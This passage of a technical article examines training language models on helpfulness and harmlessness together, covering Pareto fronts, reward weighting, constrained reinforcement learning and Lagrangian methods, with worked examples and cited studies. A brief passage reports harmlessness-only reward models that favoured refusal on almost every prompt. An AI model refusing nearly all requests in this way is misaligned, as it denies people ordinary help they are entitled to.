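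Hu and colleagues tested the theory by training a network with q = 1 on data from a robot arm to predict three torques that did not meet the condition. Across 100,000 random sets of weights, the results clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where the network did well on only one or two of the tasks. Two methods that look for updates benefiting all the tasks at once found balanced solutions in the middle. Other researchers had reported that well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat such methods on larger networks. Hu and colleagues argue that the theory offered to explain those experiments does not cover nonconvex networks, though they do not dispute the experiments themselves.

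Choosing at random between two trained networks makes the front convex again, as it does for language models. Another remedy is to use a larger network. Hu and colleagues show that a nonlinear network with nk hidden units can fit n training examples perfectly on all k tasks, which shrinks the front to a single point.

A larger language model would not remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in this way. In Hu and colleagues' networks, each task has its own output, but an assistant's helpfulness and harmlessness scores both depend on the same response. A larger model may still be able to represent more mixtures, which would bring its front closer to convex.

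### A nonconvex loss does not imply a nonconvex front

The losses used to train neural networks are nonconvex functions of the network's parameters, but this doesn't by itself make the front nonconvex. Suppose an assistant behaves like C with probability σ(θ) and like A otherwise, where θ is a single parameter. Its harmlessness, 10 − 8σ(θ), is an S-shaped function of θ, neither convex nor concave, but the achievable pairs still lie on the straight segment from A to C. The S-shape only affects how training moves along that segment.

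The two-part request shows the opposite problem. The limited model has only one parameter, and a developer could easily try all its values. But no weight selects p = 1/2, so better training at fixed weights would not help.

In Hu and colleagues' networks, the loss is nonconvex for any number of tasks because the parameters of the two layers multiply each other. Even so, with two tasks every Pareto point is optimal for some choice of weights, so a nonconvex loss does not by itself put points out of reach. When points are out of reach with three or more tasks, the cause is the shape of the achievable set, and Hu and colleagues stress that this result does not depend on the training algorithm.

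A developer can sometimes tell the problems apart by comparing weighted totals. Suppose training at w = 0.5 produces A, with a total of 6. If another method then finds a policy that scores (7, 7), for a total of 7, the weighted training stopped too early. If the other method finds B instead, there is no sign that training failed.

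## What measured helpfulness–harmlessness fronts show

B is an invented assistant, so we still need to check whether linear reward weighting also misses similar policies in trained language models. A real dent in a front of average scores would mean that one of the premises of Zhong and colleagues' convexity theorem fails, perhaps because the model is too limited. But errors in training or measurement can produce what looks like a similar dent.

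### How to recognise a dent

A Pareto-optimal policy that lies below the line joining two others indicates a dent in the front. Its distance below the line has to exceed the variation between training runs, because training the same model twice with the same weights gives slightly different policies. B's distance is easiest to measure at w = 0.5, where A and C both total 6 and B totals 5.5. Suppose retraining changes each policy's total by about 0.5 (one standard deviation). With four runs per policy, the standard error of B's half-point shortfall is about 0.31, so chance could explain the shortfall. With 16 runs per policy, the standard error falls to about 0.15, and chance is unlikely to explain it.

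Training at many weights cannot establish that a front has a dent. Each run optimises for a supported point, so a dent shows up only as a gap between neighbouring results. A gap can also come from a flat piece of a convex front, or from a stretch where a small change in weight moves the outcome a long way. If training at intermediate weights fills the gap, there was probably no dent. Otherwise, the developer needs another method to find out what lies inside it.

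Badly trained policies cause the opposite mistake, because they can lie far below the line without being on the front. Better training would raise both their scores. A plot can show only that no other *plotted* policy dominates a point, so it can't confirm that the point is on the front.

The choice of scale matters too. Researchers often compare two models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the first model's response. Some then convert win rates to Elo, a rating scale from chess, on which a win rate p corresponds to a lead of

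400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

This is not a linear function, so it bends straight lines. Suppose P and Q have the following win rates against some fixed model.

| Policy | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness Elo | Harmlessness Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 90% | 0 | 382 |
| Q | 90% | 50% | 382 | 0 |
| Even mixture of P and Q | 70% | 70% | 147 | 147 |

In win rates, the mixture lies exactly on the line from P to Q. In Elo, the midpoint of that line is (191, 191), so the mixture appears to be in a dent 44 points deep on each score. Below 50%, the conversion to Elo bends the other way and can hide a real dent. A policy that wins 27% on both measures is 3 percentage points below the line from (10%, 50%) to (50%, 10%), but in Elo it is 18 points above the line between the same endpoints. Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a constant, keeps lines straight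 and so causes neither problem.

### Fronts for helpfulness and harmlessness

Early work produced few points to plot. In 2022, Bai and colleagues moved their policies along the trade-off by changing the mix of training prompts, and reported human preferences as Elo scores. In 2023, Ramé and colleagues introduced *rewarded soups*, which trains one model for each score and then averages their parameters. This gives many trade-offs without training a model for each one, but a model with averaged parameters is not a mixture in the sense used here. It can score far below the line between the two models it averages, so a curve that dips below that line may only show that the averaging worked badly. Also in 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which extends DPO to several goals with fixed weights.

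More recent experiments vary widely in what they measured and how often they repeated it.

| Study | Model | Scores | Weightings | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, RLHF | Llama 1 and Llama 2, 7B | Average helpfulness and harmlessness rewards | 11 | Three runs on Llama 2 |
| Zhong and colleagues, DPO | Llama 1 and Llama 2, 7B | Accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons | 11 | None reported |
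| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Quality and faithfulness of summaries | 6 | Ten evaluation batches, no repeated training |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, length and clarity in mathematics | 3 | Fastest of three runs for one algorithm |
| Lu and Jiang | Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT | Instruction-following, helpfulness and conciseness | 4 | Three runs |

The Panacea experiments are the most relevant. Zhong and colleagues used BeaverTails, a dataset that labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They started from base models they had fine-tuned themselves, because publicly available chat models had already had extensive safety training and were hard to steer towards answering hazardous requests. Measurements on such a chat model might cover only the cautious end of the front.

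They plotted average rewards at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and described the fronts as smooth and convex, including those from all three Llama 2 runs. This agrees with their theorem, but they judged the shape by eye. Their main metric is *hypervolume*, the area between the front and a fixed reference point that every policy beats. Hypervolume rises when policies improve or spread out, so it does not show whether a front has a dent.

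One comparison by Zhong and colleagues shows how easily poor training can distort a measured front. They trained 11 separate Llama 1 models, one for each weight, which researchers usually treat as the best possible result. Panacea's single adjustable model produced a better and smoother front. At least some of the separate models had therefore missed the best policy for their weight, unless Panacea's slightly larger set of trained parameters gave it access to better policies. Zhong and colleagues suggest that training on many weights at once helped. Either way, a dip among the 11 models would not have been evidence of a dent in the true front. During training, harmlessness improved quickly at first, helpfulness followed, and the front became broad and convex only later.

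The responses suggest why the front might bulge outward. When a user asked how cars can be stolen, the model with all its weight on harmlessness refused. With a quarter of the weight on helpfulness, it described methods vaguely, and with more weight on helpfulness, it gave more detail. A vague answer may be both more useful and less harmful than choosing at random between a refusal and full instructions. If so, intermediate policies score above the line between the two extremes.

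Zhong and colleagues trained Panacea with DPO, using both weighted sums and Chebyshev scores. Weighted sums gave a slightly larger hypervolume, with 0.322 against 0.317 on Llama 1 and 0.337 against 0.334 on Llama 2. A large dent should have favoured Chebyshev scores, which can select points inside it, so these results are evidence against one. The evidence is weak because the differences are small enough to be noise. The convexity theorem also does not apply to the plotted score, which was the share of labelled pairs on which the model favoured the right response, not an average of fixed scores for responses.

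They thought the Chebyshev score was less suitable for RLHF, where the best attainable reward is hard to determine. Their RLHF formula also applies the score to each response before averaging, so it would not guarantee reaching the trade-offs in a front's dents.

### Gaps, weak tests and refusals

Jiang and colleagues tested SURF, their method for spacing weights, on summaries of Reddit posts. With six evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring policies was about 5.9 times the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to about 2.9 by choosing better weights, with the same amount of training for each policy. Most of the unevenness therefore came from the choice of weights and can be explained without a dent in the front. The second ratio is very uncertain, because it varied by more than 5 between evaluation batches of 64 prompts. The researchers also left out a standard measure of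 distance from the true front, because estimating that front would have required training too many models.

Lu and Jiang included a harmlessness score in one experiment, using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The model scored 0.999 out of 1 both before and after training. The score came from a classifier that detects toxic language, so a polite answer to a dangerous request would pass. Helpfulness, which they measured by word count up to 120 words, rose from 0.39 to 0.72 with no apparent loss of harmlessness. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about the shape of a real helpfulness–harmlessness front.

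Lu and colleagues came closer to testing a safety trade-off when they had a model write database queries that returned the right data and resisted injection attacks, in which a user hides commands in the input. Their methods gave better combinations of accuracy and security than fixed weights did, but secure code can also be correct, so both goals can improve together.

The trade-off between safety and over-refusal would make a better test. The two scores could be the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses and the share of innocent requests that it answers. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only reward models illustrate one extreme of this trade-off, since they favoured refusal on almost every prompt. Each score is an average over prompts, so a mixture of two policies lies exactly on the straight line between their scores.

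In this setting, a model that estimates the risk of each request and refuses everything above some threshold can easily produce a dent. Raising the threshold lets through more requests, both innocent and dangerous. If the requests in one range of estimated risk are mostly dangerous and those just above it are mostly innocent, the model has ranked them in the wrong order, and the curve has a dent there. Choosing between two thresholds at random would bridge the dent, and better risk estimates would remove it.

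### Does changing the weights reach dents?

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) claims, like Lu and colleagues, that fixed weights miss nonconvex parts of the front. It also objects that in a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for a severe safety violation. This objection is about what the developer should want, so it applies to convex fronts too. The claim about nonconvex parts is factual, and Lu and colleagues' experiments can help test it.

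In the mathematics experiments, a response counted as clear if it contained explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second". The fixed weightings put half, a third or a quarter of the weight on accuracy and split the rest equally between conciseness and clarity. The experiments compared these with two kinds of *dynamic reward weighting*, which adjusts the reward during training. Each front was drawn from policies saved during training, many of which were probably still improving.

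Their first method rewards progress along the front. After each training step, it measures how much the new policy has increased the hypervolume, and multiplies the weighted reward at the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(increase in hypervolume)

This factor lies between 0.5 and 2 and is the same for every response in the step, while the weights on the three goals stay fixed. Doubling every response's reward does not change which response is best, so the method still optimizes the same weighted sum. The factor can change how fast the model learns and how much the reward counts relative to a KL penalty, but it does not push the model into a dent.

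GRPO, one of the algorithms Lu and colleagues used, normally divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which cancels any factor common to those rewards. If they kept that step, the better scores they report for this method under GRPO must come from differences between runs or from some other detail of the training.

Their second method does change the weights. For each goal i, it computes the direction in which the model's parameters should move to improve that goal, which is the gradient g_i. It then updates the weight as

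w_i ← w_i exp( (η/μ) g_i · Σ_k g_k )

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here η is a step size and μ controls how cautiously the weights move. A goal gains weight if improving it also helps the others, or if it still has a steep gradient of its own. In one run, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

This method does not target dents in the front either. Lu and colleagues' analysis assumes that the step sizes add up to a finite total, so the weights eventually settle. From then on, the model trains on an almost fixed weighted sum, and the best policy for that sum is a supported point. The earlier changes in the weights can still help the model reach that policy by a better route.

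The reported numbers fit this explanation. For the second method, the researchers used a different learning-rate schedule and effectively turned off *clipping*, a limit on how far each update can move the policy. They retrained the fixed-weight models in the same way, so the same weights appear under two training set-ups. These are the GRPO results for the fixed weighting with 25% on accuracy, averaged over each front:

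| Weights | Training set-up | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | First | 83.7% | 650 | 0.97 |
| Fixed | Second | 83.5% | 842 | 0.95 |
| Dynamic | Second | 83.6% | 650 | 0.98 |

In the second set-up, dynamic weights gave equally accurate answers that were 23% shorter. But fixed weights had already achieved almost the same result in the first set-up, so the shape of the front does not explain why the fixed-weight model stayed at 842 tokens in the second.

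The pattern of gains also suggests that dynamic weights did not help by reaching dents in the front. A dent can exist only where goals conflict, yet Lu and colleagues found only limited gains on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shortening responses consistently reduced accuracy. The gains were larger where all three goals could improve together.

Lu and colleagues' other argument, that goals take different amounts of time to learn, has better support. When they trained on one goal at a time, conciseness peaked after about 165 steps, while clarity took more than 240. With fixed weights, training continues to optimize a goal that the model has already mastered. This is a good reason to try dynamic weights whether or not the front is convex.

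The size of the effect is harder to judge. With one algorithm, REINFORCE, runs with identical settings learned at such different speeds that the researchers ran each configuration three times and reported the fastest run. A dent would be visible only if it were larger than this variation.

### When one score falls as the others rise

Training can also lower one score while raising the rest. Lu and Jiang call this *cross-objective interference*, and they count it as occurring when one score improves while another falls from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range. Their *covariance law* predicts when interference begins.

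Let T(y) be the combined score of a response. An idealised small training step of size η multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηT(y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For small η, exp(ηT) is about 1 + ηT, so the new average of any single score r is approximately

(E[r] + η E[rT]) / (1 + η E[T]) ≈ E[r] + η (E[rT] − E[r] E[T])

The last bracket is the covariance of r and T, so a score rises when this is positive and falls when it is negative. With linear reward weighting, the covariance for helpfulness is

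Cov(h, T) = w Var(h) + (1 − w) Cov(h, s)

The first term is never negative. But the second term is negative if the model's more helpful responses are usually less harmless, and it outweighs the first when w is small enough.

This can happen even when another policy is better on both scores. Suppose a model answers a difficult prompt in three ways, and the developer trains it at w = 0.4.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted total | Initial probability |
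|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 10 | 6.8 | 50% |
| Careless answer | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 49% |
| Careful answer | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 1% |

The careful answer has the highest total, but it is so rare that it hardly affects the covariance, which is about −3.1 for helpfulness. At first, training mostly replaces careless answers with refusals. If K is the sum of the step sizes so far, the averages change as follows.

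| K | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 9.1 |

A developer who stopped at K = 1 would conclude that increasing harmlessness reduces helpfulness. By K = 3, the policy is better on both scores than it was at K = 0 or K = 1. A real training run might never get that far, because it learns from a limited sample of responses, which may not include the careful answer often enough.

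Lu and Jiang's measurements only partly support the law. In a test of instruction-following, they scored helpfulness by word count, up to 150 words. The helpfulness score's covariance with the combined score was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value while instruction-following gained 0.19. But in mathematics, accuracy fell from about 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was almost never negative. They note that the law describes a single step and does not predict where training ends.

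Interference also depended heavily on the model. Lu and Jiang ran the nine established methods and one of their own on three small models and found interference in 19 of the 30 runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models. Size did not explain the difference. With dynamic weights, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base but fell from 0.74 to 0.51 on the similarly sized Ministral-8B-IFT. To explain the difference, Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall when a model gives little probability to the best response, as with the careful answer above, or when its updates for different tokens cancel out.

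Dents are a poor explanation for these results, because accuracy fell on both Qwen2.5 models even under the Chebyshev score. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the weighted sum caused interference, which looks more like a dent. But Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, avoided the interference there while still training on a weighted sum. COVER raises the weight on a score when that score's covariance with the training signal drops below a target. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the highest target they tried raised the accuracy weight from a third of the total to 74%. Final accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.44, and conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

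Some interference between goals may be optimal under the chosen weights. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone, its accuracy reached 0.54, compared with 0.36 when they weighted all three goals equally. But the equally weighted model averaged 0.77 across the three goals and the accuracy-only model averaged 0.68, so the less accurate model was better by the equal weighting.

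Weighted totals can be compared across runs only if the scores are measured the same way in each run. In the instruction-following test, the model that Lu and Jiang trained with equal weights had a total of 0.77 at those weights, while one they trained with 55% of the weight on helpfulness had 0.85 at the same equal weights. The gap suggests that the first model fell well short of its maximum, but it might come entirely from the conciseness score, which compares each response with the average length of earlier responses in the same run. The second model favoured longer responses, so its conciseness was measured against an easier standard.

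### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tests convexity directly. The closest comparison comes from outside language models. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) trained a network to edit other networks so that they meet requirements such as fairness. In a single comparison of plots on census data, weighted sums and a search method that doesn't assume a convex front produced similar-looking fronts. The search method covered much of the front with fewer settings, as one would expect if weighted sums bunch their results together.

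A direct test on a language model would need two scores that are plain averages over held-out prompts, such as the refusal and answer rates described above, measured the same way in every run. Researchers would train at several weights, repeat each run with different random seeds, and keep adding weights between the two whose scores are furthest apart. They could then choose at random, for each prompt, between the policies on either side of that gap. This mixture needs no further training and shows where the straight line between the two policies' scores lies.

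Researchers would next look for single models inside the gap, using a method that can select unsupported points, such as a Chebyshev score on the averages or a safety floor. A model on or above the line would rule out a dent at that point. If repeated runs with ample training all ended clearly below the line, a dent would become plausible.

Failing to find a good policy does not prove that none exists. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several nonlinear scores with PPO, a standard training algorithm, and reports that they failed in practice, even though some could in theory reach nonconvex regions. One score distorted PPO's estimate of how much better an action was than expected. Researchers would therefore need to run their method on a problem with a known dent to check that it can find the dent. Jiang and colleagues similarly tested the Chebyshev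 version of SURF on two artificial problems with nonconvex fronts.

The last step would be to train a single model to imitate the mixture's responses. If it matched the mixture's scores, then one model can represent a policy on the line, and the earlier runs had failed to find it. If it fell short no matter how long it trained, the likely cause would be the model's limited capacity. Developers could then compare how far the front dips below the line with the cost of running two models instead of one.

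## Safety as a constraint, and how constraints are solved

When A, B and C are the only policies available, a safety floor of 6 selects B, which no weight can do. However, reinforcement learning maximises a reward and has no direct way to enforce a floor. The usual methods therefore turn the floor back into a weight but let that weight change during training.

### A floor for every Pareto point

The *epsilon-constraint method* keeps one score as the objective and sets a limit on each of the others. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) credits it to Haimes and colleagues in 1971. For an assistant, the problem is

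maximise H(π) subject to S(π) ≥ s_min

To reach a particular Pareto point P, the developer sets the floor at P's harmlessness. Every policy that meets this floor is at least as harmless as P. If one of them were also more helpful, it would dominate P, so P would not be on the front. P is therefore among the most helpful policies that meet the floor. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the front, so it also holds for points in a dent.

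| Floor | Assistants that meet it | Most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | A, B and C | C |
| Above 2, up to 6 | A and B | B |
| Above 6, up to 10 | A | A |
| Above 10 | None | None |

B is the best policy for a wide range of floors, so the developer doesn't need to know B's exact score. But a floor can be too high for any policy to meet, as *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) points out.

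With a floor of 4, the assistant at (5, 5) from the earlier example ties with B on helpfulness, although B dominates it. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes the usual remedy of adding a small multiple of the other scores to the objective. With a multiple of 0.01, B gets 5.06 and the other assistant gets 5.05. *A Multiobjective Approach for Sector Duration Optimization in Stereotactic Radiosurgery Treatment Planning* (2021) notes that every solution of this modified problem is Pareto-optimal, and that suitable floors can in theory reach every Pareto point.

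### Constrained Markov decision processes

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually state the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). This is a Markov decision process with extra rewards, each of which has a required minimum:

maximise V₀(π) subject to V_i(π) ≥ b_i for i = 1, …, m

Here V₀ is the average discounted return on the main reward, V_i is the return on the i-th extra reward, and b_i is its floor. Some papers, including *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), use costs with a ceiling instead, which only changes the signs.

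A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear programme in the occupancy measure, and standard software can solve linear programmes exactly. But Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* that writing down the programme requires the transition probabilities, which are rarely known. For a language model, it would also require a variable for every possible pair of text and next token, so developers have to train a network instead.

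*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) distinguishes two goals a developer might have for this training. *Safe exploration* requires the constraints to hold throughout training, as with a robot that could hurt someone while learning, whereas *safe convergence* requires only the final policy to meet them. The paper places language model fine-tuning in the second group, so a run may fall below the safety floor during training as long as the released policy doesn't.

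### From a floor to a moving weight

The *Lagrangian* combines the objective and the floor in one expression:

L(π, λ) = H(π) + λ(S(π) − s_min), with λ ≥ 0

The number λ is the *multiplier*. Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy misses the floor, the bracket is negative, and the opponent can make L as low as they like by choosing a large enough λ. If the policy meets the floor, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to H(π). To get the highest L against this opponent, a developer must therefore choose the most helpful policy that meets the floor, which is the original problem.

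In practice, the developer alternates between two steps. The first trains the policy with λ fixed. The second measures harmlessness and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ − η(S(π) − s_min))

The step size η controls how fast λ moves. The bracket is the derivative of L with respect to λ, so each update is a small step towards the opponent's best choice. The multiplier rises when the policy is below the floor and falls when it is above.

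During the first step, the term −λs_min is the same for every policy, so training maximises H + λS. Dividing by 1 + λ turns this into linear reward weighting with w = 1/(1 + λ). So at each moment, constrained training is training on a weighted reward, and any algorithm that handles a single reward can do it. The floor s_min affects training only through the changes in λ.

Suppose we apply this method to the three assistants with a floor of 6, η at 0.1 and λ starting at 0, and each training step finds the best assistant for the current λ. C is best at first but falls 4 points below the floor, so λ rises to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.2. At 1.2, A is best and exceeds the floor by 4 points, so λ falls back to 0.8, where C is best again. Training then alternates between A and C forever and never produces B.

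### The duality gap

For any λ, a policy that meets the floor has L(π, λ) ≥ H(π), because the added term is not negative. The largest value of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the helpfulness of any policy that meets the floor. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that minimizes this bound, and the *duality gap* is the difference between the minimized bound and the greatest helpfulness achievable within the floor.

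With a floor of 6, the Lagrangian is 2 + 4λ for A, 5 for B and 10 − 4λ for C.

| λ | A | B | C | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The lowest bound is 6, at λ = 1. The best assistant that meets the floor is B, with a helpfulness of 5, so the gap is 1.

The even mixture of A and C scores 6 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it gains exactly that missing point over B. Allowing mixtures leaves every bound in the table unchanged, because a mixture's Lagrangian is the average of its parts' Lagrangians and so never exceeds the larger of them. The dual problem therefore gives the best result achievable with mixtures, even if the developer can't use them. The alternating run above matches the even mixture, because half of its later rounds produce A and half produce C.

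### When the gap is zero

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for a broad class of problems. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy exceeds every floor, which is known as *Slater's condition*. The policy can be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state, so it may choose actions at random.

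The proof uses a standard theorem: the duality gap is zero if the best value is a concave function of the floor and Slater's condition holds. Without mixtures, the best helpfulness among the three assistants is not concave. It is 10 at a floor of 2 and 2 at a floor of 10, so a concave function would have to be at least 6 at a floor of 6, but B offers only 5. With mixtures, the best helpfulness is 12 − s_min for floors between 2 and 10, which is linear and therefore concave. Paternain and colleagues derive the same property for reinforcement learning in general from the convexity of occupancy measures, which also made the front of average returns convex.

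A real network can't represent every policy, so the researchers also proved an approximate version. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the network's parameters comes close to it, in the sense that the differences in action probabilities add up to at most ε in every state. Then the dual value for the network falls short of the ideal best value by at most

(B₀ + ‖λ‖₁B) ε / (1 − γ)

Here B₀ and B are bounds on the main reward and on the extra rewards, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the best multipliers for slightly higher floors. With B₀ = B = 1, ‖λ‖₁ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.2, while returns can be as high as 10. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because small errors in the policy accumulate over a long task.

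Paternain and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent had to reach its goal over one of two bridges. The unsafe bridge gave the shorter route, but the agent had to avoid it with 99% probability. When the researchers found the exact best route for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When they instead took a single step of ordinary policy training, the gap shrank more slowly. The gap grew as they made the policy coarser by forcing neighbouring squares to share the same behaviour, and the coarsest policy never learned the task. They acknowledge that many networks in use are not rich enough for the theorem, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A language model seems better suited because it outputs a probability for every token, but the earlier two-part request example shows that a limited model can still fail.

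When the duality gap is zero, weights and floors trace the same front, as Paternain and colleagues note. For average scores and a rich enough policy, a floor reaches only trade-offs that a suitable weight also supports. This removes the most quoted technical argument for constraints in the setting closest to ordinary RLHF. A gap can still appear with tail costs or, as Ma and colleagues showed, when users are uncertain.

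### Getting one policy out of the process

A duality gap of zero means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but training at the best multiplier may still not return the right policy, as the robot that monitors three regions showed. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard guarantees for multiplier methods share this weakness. They hold for a mixture of all the policies from training, which is impractical to store. The last policy, which developers normally deploy, may badly violate the floor.

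Their remedy is an entropy bonus, which, like a KL penalty, gives each λ a single best policy that changes smoothly as λ moves. The effect is easy to see with a single prompt and the responses of A and C. If the bonus has a coefficient of 1, the probability of C's response is

p = σ(8 − 8λ)

where σ is the logistic function. Starting again from λ = 0 with η = 0.1, the multiplier goes to about 0.40, 0.79, 1.06, 0.96 and 1.02, and settles at 1. There p is 1/2, so the final policy is the even mixture, and it meets the floor of 6 by itself.

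Lu, Lin and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for the last policy. If the developer solves the problem almost fully for each value of λ, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² policy updates. With one policy update per multiplier update, which is closer to what people do, it takes on the order of 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error could take about 11 times as many updates. The proofs cover policies stored as tables and a simple class of parametrised policies, but not large neural networks.

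A cruder protection is to train towards a floor slightly higher than the real one. Bai, Bedi and colleagues proved that a suitable margin can eliminate the remaining violation without worsening the convergence rate.

### A problem with a real gap

When the front has a dent and mixing isn't possible, the multiplier method has a harder job. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a problem in one variable:

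minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2

A simple example, adapted from a pair of blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova, is to minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2. As x rises, cos x falls and sin x grows, so the solution is the largest x the constraint permits, x = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.6, x is about 0.64 and the objective is 0.8. The possible pairs (cos x, sin x) form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, where both quantities would be lowest, so the whole Pareto front is concave.

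A fixed penalty c gives the objective

cos x + c sin x

The second derivative of cos x + c sin x is −cos x − c sin x, which is negative between 0 and π/2, so the curve is concave and its minimum is always at an endpoint. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint fails. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the constraint holds with far more room than necessary and the objective is as bad as it can be. If c is 1, both endpoints are minima.

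Knowing the right multiplier doesn't help. For ε = 0.6 it is 0.75, which makes the slope of the penalised objective zero at the solution. But the objective is shaped like an arch, so the point with zero slope is the top. At c = 0.75 the penalised objective is 1.25 at the solution, 1 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = π/2. Since the objective is being minimised, the solution is the worst point on the curve.

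Updating the multiplier λ during training isn't enough either. Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *How We Can Make Machine Learning Algorithms Tunable*, explain that λ keeps growing while the solution x violates the constraint. λ is still large when x crosses into the permitted region, so it pushes x well past the boundary. Then λ decays, and the objective pulls x back into violation. Degrave and Korshunova compare λ to the potential energy of an oscillating system. In Ramirez and colleagues' version, the plain method either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at one end of the interval, depending on ε.

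### How damping works

The fix is to make the weight respond to the current violation as well as to the accumulated past. The *augmented Lagrangian* does this with a squared term:

cos x + λ(sin x − ε) + (c/2)(sin x − ε)²

(For an inequality, the squared term switches off once the constraint holds with enough slack.) The slope of this expression is the slope of the ordinary Lagrangian with λ replaced by

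λ + c(sin x − ε)

Each step still follows a weighted sum, but the weight rises as soon as x crosses the boundary and drops as soon as x returns.

The squared term also adds upward curvature. At the solution for ε = 0.6, the ordinary Lagrangian has a second derivative of −1.25, and the squared term adds 0.64c, so the total is positive when c exceeds about 1.95. The solution is then a local minimum, and gradient descent can converge to it.

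Many deep-learning projects use a different fix from control engineering, the *PI controller* (for "proportional–integral"). Writing v_t for the violation at step t, it updates the multiplier by

λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + ηv_t + ω(v_t − v_{t−1}))

The last term is negative whenever the violation is shrinking, so it acts as a brake. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that with ω = c and matching starting points, the two methods train the model identically when the constraint is an equality. For inequalities such as a safety floor, the methods can follow different paths but can still settle at the same solutions. The equivalence breaks down if the developer takes several policy steps between multiplier updates, and the paper recommends the explicit augmented Lagrangian in that case.

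With this damping, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer at every level they tried, from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.8. But in this example, damping works only if c exceeds (1 − ε²)^(−3/2), which is about 1.0 at ε = 0.1, 4.6 at ε = 0.8 and 12.1 at ε = 0.9. Their setting corresponds to c = 12, so it would probably have failed at ε = 0.9. In a real problem, the developer can't calculate the threshold because it depends on the unknown solution. Choosing a huge c as a precaution makes the problem badly conditioned and can slow training. Belouadah and colleagues adjust the extra correction to the local steepness of the constraint, making it strong where training barely changes the safety score and weak where training changes it sharply. On simulated navigation and movement tasks, their method returned to safety faster than the methods they compared it with.

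The same squared term selects B. A and B meet the floor, so with λ = 0 and c = 1 they score 2 and 5. C misses the floor by 4 and loses 8 points, which leaves it at 2. The bound is now 5, B's actual helpfulness, so the gap has closed without any mixing.

Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, proved that the augmented Lagrangian closes the gap for nonconvex learning problems under fairly mild conditions, such as continuous losses. They tested it on predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, with constraints that limited how much a prediction could change when only a protected attribute changed. When they switched the defendant's gender, the last model from the ordinary Lagrangian changed 7.6% of its predictions, while the last model from the augmented version changed 1.5%. Choosing at random among the ordinary method's models gave accuracy and fairness comparable to the augmented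 version's, so the main gain was being able to use a single model.

These guarantees assume that training finds the best model for each multiplier, or that it starts near a solution. Neither is certain for a large network. *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2025) notes that specialists seldom use the ordinary Lagrangian directly on nonconvex problems, because its updates often lack convergence guarantees. The ordinary Lagrangian is still the usual choice in deep learning, where it often works well enough.

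### A penalty on the violation alone

A fixed coefficient can solve these problems if it applies only to the amount by which a policy misses the floor:

H(π) − κ max(0, s_min − S(π))

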